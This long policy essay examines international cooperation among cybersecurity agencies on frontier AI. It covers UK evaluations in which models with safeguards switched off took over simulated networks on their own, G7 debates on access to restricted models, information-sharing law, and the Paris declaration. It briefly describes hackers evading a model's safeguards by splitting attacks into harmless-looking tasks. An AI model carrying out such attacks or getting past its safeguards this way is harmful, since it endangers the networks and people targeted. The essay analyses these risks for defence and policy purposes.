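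OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations, and the institute concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This made the argument about access to Mythos look rather narrow, because agencies needed a way to get access to whichever model was strongest at the time.

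By December the institute had built a harder network, Zero Energy. Its earlier networks were deliberately vulnerable, but specialists had reviewed Zero Energy's design, and nobody had planted vulnerabilities in it. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the testers switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest takeover took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

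A mistake in setting up the test also gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. In April the institute had promised to build simulations with both stronger security and active defenders. Zero Energy has the stronger security but not the defenders, so a company whose staff notice an intruder and cut the connection might still do much better than the simulated one. I would not be reassured by this if I ran a small company without such staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC was not reassured either, and told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

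Publishing was a sensible way to share these results. The networks were invented, so publishing the scores exposes no weakness in a real company, and the BSI can read the report as soon as everyone else. Allies learn from it that an attack is now possible and cheap, which is reason enough to tell companies to repair their systems faster, though they don't learn which of their own systems could be breached.

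### The Evian summit

G7 leaders met in Evian on 15 June, three days after the American order, but their texts show little sign of it. They adopted nine statements, none of them on AI alone, and put their main passage on frontier models in a statement about economic growth.

In that passage, the G7 leaders asked the financial Cyber Expert Group to share more information "as appropriate" and identify good practice. They also encouraged "further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups". The agencies were already holding such a dialogue, so the encouragement was at most a sign of political support. The leaders did not mention access to models.

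G7 leaders did discuss access in private. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), citing unnamed sources in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported a possible scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. Techpartner.news described it as a possible way around the American restrictions. The partners could be countries or companies, and the difference matters for agencies. If France were a trusted partner, ANSSI could presumably expect access, but if the partner were a French bank, ANSSI might still have to ask the bank what it had found.

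Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules for AI, and Canada was in favour, but the lunch where they presented the idea had no binding outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum with accepted standards for testing. These proposals may still be good, but companies that sell models have an interest in rules that also bind their competitors.

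Emmanuel Macron said at his closing press conference that the leaders had agreed to work on a platform for democracies to set common standards and share what they learned about AI's effects on security. Ministers were to finish this work in September. The G7's digital ministers followed up on the Evian summit at their online meeting on 20 October. 春夏冬 reports in a detailed summary of the chair's statement that the ministers wanted to build on voluntary cooperation with developers, but the summary lists no measure on trusted-partner access.

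By December there was still no public scheme that listed partners or gave criteria for choosing them. ENISA's access is the closest thing to one, but it came from the Commission's own talks with Anthropic, which had started before the summit. Glasswing has grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO. In practice, allies have gained access case by case, and the American government has shown that it can interrupt that access without warning.

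### Restrict, share or build

Restricting access to a model like Mythos is meant to keep it from hostile governments. Every additional user is another account that such a government could steal or misuse, and a state that gets the model could attack far more networks with the same number of hackers. Anthropic had restricted Mythos before any government told it to. Macron thought it good that American officials recognised the danger, though he called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026).

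The June order was a poor way to pursue that purpose. According to the German Marshall Fund, Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the demonstration attack that had prompted the order. Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did. Switching off Fable 5 therefore took little away from attackers, but it took tools away from defenders, including Americans, for more than two weeks. More than 100 senior security specialists from the United States and allied countries signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

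These objections are weaker against restricting Mythos 5, because Chinese developers seemed unlikely to match it soon. Keeping it from rivals could give defenders time to repair their systems. But those defenders include German hospitals and Japanese banks, which need the results of the search even if they don't need the model.

The main argument for sharing with allies is that European and American financial systems depend on each other. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made this argument at the lunch and said it was therefore in both sides' interest for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, The National reported. An intruder who enters a European bank through an unrepaired flaw may well reach its American partners. Macron wanted the agencies to cooperate first, so that governments would have a reliable relationship on security before settling the rest.

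The United States could instead keep the models to itself and share only the software flaws they find. That would lower the risk of misuse, and channels for reporting flaws already exist. But allies would then depend on Americans to decide whose software to search, and they might not want to send a foreign government the code for systems such as their tax software. Limited access, such as ENISA has, is a reasonable compromise if agencies can count on keeping it during an attack.

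Events in June gave Europeans good reason to doubt that, and so to want models of their own. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. The French bank BNP Paribas had already expanded its work with the French AI company Mistral to prepare for models like Mythos. In July the Commission announced an action plan with a competition for European security tools, more investment in European models, and a centre for evaluating AI that should open in 2027 (European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

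Europe is well behind in computing power and money, and a European model offers limited protection if it misses flaws that an attacker's model can find. The German Marshall Fund considers full independence neither achievable nor a practical goal. However, a weaker model can still be useful. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told European politicians in May that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with less sophisticated models. A European model of that kind could keep searching public systems for flaws if the US government cut off access to the stronger one.

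Governments can combine these policies. Bitter (2026) observed in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the other G7 members intended to seek both American cooperation and greater independence. The two aims can support each other, since a government with a usable alternative has less to lose when negotiating for access. Allies already have some leverage. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea make equipment and components that the AI industry needs, and the United States can't enforce effective export controls on AI without their help.

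## Why cooperation on AI has lagged behind other cyber cooperation

Whether cooperation on AI lags behind other cyber cooperation depends on the measure. Agencies were quick to publish advice on AI but still exchange little evidence about it. The dispute over Mythos makes their cooperation on AI look slow.

### Five measures of lag

The table compares AI with older subjects. The last column is a matter of judgement, especially for standing channels and binding duties.

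| Measure | Other cyber cooperation | AI | Is AI behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a first joint text | Varies; often many years | November 2023, a year after ChatGPT | No |
| Joint advisories with technical detail | At least nine between November 2024 and August 2025 | One on software for fake accounts, July 2024; apparently none on misuse of a frontier model | Yes |
| Standing channels | FIRST since 1990; EU CSIRTs network since 2017 | Network of AI institutes since 2024, for testing | Partly |
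| Joint exercises | Cyber Storm since 2006; Cyber Europe since 2010 | Two American exercises in 2024, with foreign guests | Yes |
| Binding duties | NIS 2 in the EU; few between other countries | Developers report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act | Hardly |

How long the agencies took to act depends on the starting date. Agencies from 18 countries published their guidelines on secure AI about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is fast. But researchers had shown by the end of 2013, ten years before the guidelines, that tiny changes to a picture could fool an image classifier.

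Cooperation on AI is well behind other cyber cooperation on technical advisories. None of the eight joint texts on AI names an attacker or lists an internet address. One exception, outside that series, is a July 2024 warning by American, Canadian and Dutch agencies. It described Meliorator, AI-assisted software that people linked to the Russian broadcaster RT used to run fake accounts on X. The investigators could study the software, so they presumably didn't need an AI company's logs.

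This measure slightly exaggerates the lag, because an ordinary advisory may list the addresses of hackers who used a model without mentioning AI. The shortage is of information specific to AI, such as prompts, account records and test results.

The first permanent channels for cooperation formed about equally quickly in cybersecurity and AI. Security teams founded FIRST, a forum for people who handle incidents, in 1990, two years after the Morris worm spread across the early internet. The AI institutes formed their network two years after ChatGPT's release, but it is for testing rather than incident response.

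The United States has included its Five Eyes partners in Cyber Storm, a large exercise, since 2006. In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI with companies, and some foreign officials attended. In October 2026, the G7's finance ministers promised another but set no date for it.

Binding duties are rare in both AI and other cyber cooperation. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This requirement came earlier in AI's development than any comparable duty did for ordinary hacking, but it doesn't oblige the AI Office to warn a cybersecurity agency in Japan or Canada.

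### The comparison with post-quantum cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break the methods that protect most internet traffic. It is a good comparison for AI security because the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group handles both. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said the group was "renewing" a commitment on post-quantum cryptography in May 2025, so the subject wasn't new to its members.

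Even so, the group published on AI first, with an initial paper in June 2025 and a full template in May 2026. The members adopted a post-quantum statement during Canada's presidency in 2025, but ANSSI's *G7 Cybersecurity Working Group Statement on preparing for a post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) is dated 1 June 2026. The group may therefore have negotiated the two subjects only months apart.

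The group followed this on 3 September with a call to action, which all seven agencies signed. ANSSI's *Transition post-quantique* describes it as an appeal to decision-makers that builds on the more technical statement. *G7 Urges Fast-Track on Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agencies asked organisations to list where they use encryption, find out what depends on it, and replace it as they renew their equipment. These requests are no more demanding than the advice on AI, and less detailed than a template with 50 elements.

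The G7's finance officials, by contrast, published on quantum computing before AI. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Planning for the Opportunities and Risks of Quantum Computing* (2024) came out a year before their statement on AI. The group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which sets no regulatory expectations, followed in January 2026. The order in which a group publishes probably depends more on its chairs and members than on the difficulty of the subject.

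From 2027, France's ANSSI will stop vetting products that lack quantum-safe encryption, Poireault reports. A similar rule for AI would be much harder to write, because evaluators can check which encryption method a product uses, but there is no equally simple way yet to check whether a language model will resist manipulation.

Cooperation on AI has not fallen behind cooperation on quantum computing in issuing guidance, but it lags behind cooperation on ordinary hacking in exchanging evidence. Ordinary hacking is the better comparison for evidence because no one is known to have broken into a network with a quantum computer, so the agencies have no such intruders to warn each other about.

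### What a country index found

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led an assessment of how well 24 countries, including the whole G7, had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. They did so for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. One of their 22 indicators covers cross-border notification of risks, case sharing and joint exercises. Its grades work as follows:

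| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A sharing arrangement that explicitly covers AI, a joint notice or guidance on AI, and a multinational exercise with an AI scenario |
| A | The exercise, and either the arrangement or the joint text |
| B | Any one of the three |
| C | Membership of an emergency network such as FIRST |
| D | None of these |

Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) earned an S or an A, the index's term for which is "relatively stable arrangements". More than half (at least thirteen) had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards work, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Governments evidently find it easier to take part in international discussions about AI than to report to each other.

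The grade depends largely on exercises. A country that signed all eight joint texts on AI, as Britain has, and made sharing agreements with several allies would still get only a B if it had never joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. The low figure is therefore stronger evidence of a lack of exercises than of a lack of sharing.

The index probably also misses some of what agencies do. It relies on public information up to the end of August 2026, and its information on exercises comes mainly from reports by regional groups such as APCERT, which connects response teams in the Asia-Pacific. It doesn't count general cybersecurity channels as arrangements for AI, so if Canada used the usual Five Eyes systems to warn Australia about a misused model, neither country's grade would change. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding no evidence of an arrangement doesn't prove that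 none exists.

The index also has no scores for how well the same countries cooperate against ordinary hacking, so it can't establish a lag by itself. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. American agencies accused Alibaba and MiniMax of copying American models, but it is hard to see what either company would gain from a low score on joint exercises.

### Companies hold much of the evidence

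A good explanation has to show why agencies exchange less evidence about AI than about ordinary hacking. It also has to account for why this gap already existed in 2023 and 2024.

The most convincing one is that AI companies hold the evidence specific to AI, as Anthropic did in the espionage campaign run through Claude.

When hackers use an AI model, its provider may be the only one with evidence of how they used it. Companies also hold much of the evidence about ordinary hacking, and seven of them openly helped with the Salt Typhoon advisory. In those cases, though, the victim has its own logs and several security companies may be watching the same intruder, so if one keeps quiet, an agency can ask another. AI companies also have less incentive than security companies to expose hackers, because doing so tells customers that criminals use their product rather than advertising their skill.

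The usual remedy is an information sharing and analysis centre, an organisation through which companies in one industry pool warnings. Its staff can remove a company's name from a warning before passing it to the others. Banks have had one since 1999. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such a centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

Experts see value in sharing information about AI threats. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Dedicated systems for sharing threats and incidents came second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. They came sixth for cost-effectiveness, while plans for responding to incidents came third. With so few experts, the difference between third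 and sixth may not mean much.

Some of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, and they disclose this at length. The conflict of interest seems less serious here than for their proposals on testing and auditing, which match what one of those companies sells.

An American centre would do little for other countries unless they could take part. The Action Plan described it as a way to share information across American critical infrastructure, and the experts ranked sharing among AI companies, industry and government without mentioning foreign governments. The largest AI companies have already agreed to share information about threats with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A new centre would add most if it connected these companies with agencies and with the hospitals and power companies that attackers target.

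It would also need reliable funding. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding a similar centre for American state and local governments.

### Findings that are useful in attacks or worth money

Some governments may not want to share what they learn. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company in 2017, after others had obtained the agency's attack code. Microsoft released a fix that March. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw on machines without the fix and disrupted hospitals in Britain, one of America's closest allies. A government that discovered how to make an AI model break into networks might also be tempted to keep the method secret.

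Companies have a commercial reason to keep security failures private. A developer whose model failed a security test would not want competitors, or a foreign ministry about to buy the model, to learn the details.

But ordinary software flaws are useful in attacks too, and agencies still report them. GCHQ's published procedure for handling flaws starts from the assumption that disclosure is best. AI may be different because a method of attacking with it could work against many kinds of software for months, whereas a secret flaw in Windows loses much of its value once Microsoft repairs it. There is no public evidence that any agency has withheld a model's test results for this reason, so the explanation rests on agencies having a motive to do so.

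Agencies can partly address this problem by sharing the result without the method, as the British AI Security Institute did with Mythos. They can also report a flaw to the software's maintainers without describing how they got a model to find it.

### Divided responsibility

Reports about AI often go to bodies other than the cybersecurity agency. The EU's AI Office receives them under the AI Act. California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services.

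International agreements follow the same division. Germany's new AI safety institute, DE-AISI, agreed to cooperate with France's INESIA alongside the two countries' ministries, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. ANSSI is involved through INESIA, but it usually works with the BSI on technical papers.

The involvement of many kinds of agencies slows cooperation on AI, but it can't be the main cause. Ordinary hacking also involves police, spies, soldiers and diplomats, yet 23 agencies of several kinds signed the Salt Typhoon advisory. They had worked together for years and knew who was in charge of what. Responsibility for AI is less clear, and a BSI official who needs an urgent answer from Washington might reasonably call CISA, the NSA or the Commerce Department's AI institute.

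A list of contacts would solve much of this, and the high-level G7 group that ministers considered in October could settle disputes about who leads. But neither step would give an agency evidence that no government has.

### American law on sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or with the US government. It also gives them some protection from competition law and exempts what they submit from freedom-of-information requests. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it six weeks later, at first only until 30 January 2026. Such short extensions make it hard for companies' lawyers to plan around these protections.

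Even if the act were permanent, it would cover sharing only with the federal government and "non-federal entities", a term that excludes foreign governments. The act would not protect Anthropic if it sent account records directly to the BSI. Anthropic could send the records to CISA instead, but CISA might not forward them.

Congress also wrote the act with attacks on computer systems in mind. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards would probably qualify as a way of defeating a security control. It is less clear whether records of thousands of paying customers asking a model ordinary questions would qualify, even if those customers were copying the model.

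Secrecy also makes it harder for governments to share intelligence with AI companies. Gekker and colleagues want governments to give these companies classified intelligence about who is trying to attack them. But employees would need security clearances, and agencies would need the originator's consent to share the intelligence with companies from other countries.

Yet companies share quite a lot despite the law. Anthropic gave indicators from the espionage campaign to other companies under private agreements. There seems to be no public case of lawyers stopping an AI company from warning a foreign agency, though one would be unlikely to come to light. A permanent act that named allied agencies as permitted recipients would remove an excuse for silence, but companies could still choose not to share.

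### Disagreement about regulation

At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that governments should put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. Emmanuel Macron answered that AI needed rules to move forward (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The disagreement has affected even voluntary measures. G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents at Evian in June 2026, but their texts didn't mention the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process, which had just been updated (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

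However, agencies can exchange an internet address without agreeing about regulation. American agencies have also signed texts that support new requirements. The September post-quantum call to action, for example, lists building quantum-safe encryption into cybersecurity requirements as a priority.

The disagreement matters more when the recipient of a warning is a regulator. A developer that tells the EU's AI Office about a weakness may be supplying evidence for a fine, and the American government may not want to help supply it. Governments could reduce these concerns by promising not to use warnings as evidence in enforcement, much as Britain's NCSC does not share companies' reports with the data protection regulator unless the companies consent.

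Qiao and colleagues suggest that countries keep their own national rules but use the same basic fields in incident reports, name specialist contacts, and agree on when to escalate a problem and how fast to respond. This is sensible because governments can fill in the same form even if they disagree about what the law should be, though they would still have to agree on what an AI incident is.

### American cuts and withdrawals

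CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025. In January 2026 the United States announced it would leave 66 international organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber defences, and a centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats such as sabotage and disinformation.

These decisions probably reduced what the United States can offer its partners. Departing analysts take their foreign contacts with them, and fewer people are left to answer requests from small countries. But technical advisories on AI were already lacking before the cuts. Leaving the two organisations should also have had little direct effect on the exchange of fresh evidence about intruders, because neither was a main channel for it.

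The United States has also remained active in technical work. CISA led the guidance on software lists that bodies from 14 countries issued in July 2026, and American agencies signed the post-quantum call in September. The cuts are more likely to hinder future cooperation than to explain the lag so far. If foreign agencies begin to get evidence about AI mainly through Washington, because the largest developers are American, a weakened CISA could delay it. Allies can take over drafting guidance, as Australia has, but they can't replace CISA's relationships with American companies. Direct contacts between those companies and foreign agencies would reduce the risk.

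### Canada's proposed board

In September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts. It would be a "technology stability board" that evaluates models before their release. He had raised AI safety with other G20 countries a few days earlier. BNN Bloomberg reported that the prime minister, Mark Carney, had suggested a body similar to the Financial Stability Board.

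The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use it to agree on standards and review one another's progress. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but its work includes a common format, published in 2025, that banks can use to report cyber incidents to different authorities. A similar format for AI incidents would help national cybersecurity agencies.

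But the Financial Stability Board doesn't inspect banks before they open, so Solomon's board would need powers or voluntary access that the Financial Stability Board lacks. If submitting models were voluntary, the board would depend on developers' goodwill, as the British institute does. Compulsory submission would require governments to pass laws, and the American government would have to accept foreign scrutiny of American models before their release. In September 2026 it did not seem close to accepting that, since it had interrupted even the British institute's access to new models.

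Membership is another problem. China and Russia belong to the Financial Stability Board. An AI security board that included them could discuss general standards, but the Five Eyes would be unlikely to send it a report on how a model breaks into power stations. A board of close allies would get better information but have a weaker claim to represent the world.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on a declaration about AI safety and security. Its third commitment, on information sharing, reporting and early warning, is the most relevant to the agencies. The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" and said these should build on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. They wanted to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information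 about serious ones among companies and governments.

The declaration's signatories promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The declaration sets no deadline for a warning and doesn't say which office should receive it.

The other two commitments cover model evaluation and the responsibilities of governments and companies. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models they control. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. These could be important because an employee may be the only person willing to tell outsiders about an incident that a company wants to hide.

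The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. On this list, which seems to be the latest, Germany, Italy and the United States were the only G7 countries still missing. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the matters on which the signatories want urgent results.

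A missing signature does not necessarily mean that a government opposes a declaration's aims. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025 but signed this one. France did not sign a September call by leaders of more than twenty countries for stronger human supervision of advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, it hosted a declaration that cites the call approvingly. Germany did not sign, but it probably does not oppose the aims, since it had agreed to work with France on AI safety and the German company Black Forest Labs signed.

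The most important missing signature is the American government's. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but didn't sign the declaration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did sign, so agencies in the signatory countries can now point to a public promise when they ask for information. But the American government could still tell those companies to withhold it, and Google and Meta have made no such promise. Stanciuc also noted that the declaration sets no common limits on risk and reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized it as lacking enforcement power.

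### Which obstacles each remedy would remove

| Obstacle | American sharing centre | Canada's board | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hold the evidence | Helps its members | Helps if developers have to submit models | Helps if companies keep their promises |
| Findings useful in attacks or worth money | Helps with removing companies' names | Little change | Covers non-sensitive results only |
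| Divided responsibility | Helps within the United States | Gives governments one place to meet | Names no office |
| Sharing law and liability | Needs action by Congress | Little change without new laws | Asks governments to clarify liability for large-scale damage |
| Disagreement about regulation | Little affected by it | Needs agreement first | Leaves it in place |
| Reduced American capacity | Needs American money and staff | Could spread the work | Could let allies deal with companies directly |

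While Anthropic was still investigating the 2025 espionage campaign, a sharing centre could have told other American AI companies which accounts and methods to look for. A European ministry among the targets would have gained little from this unless the centre had foreign members.

Canada's board might have tested the model before its release and still missed the danger, because the hackers split each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The board could have helped more after the attacks, by giving governments a common form for reporting what had happened.

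Under the Paris declaration, Anthropic and the French government would both have committed to sharing timely information about such an incident. An official at ANSSI could have cited that commitment when asking Anthropic for the relevant prompts and account records. Anthropic could have replied that the records were confidential, or that it had already informed the American authorities, without clearly breaking its commitment.
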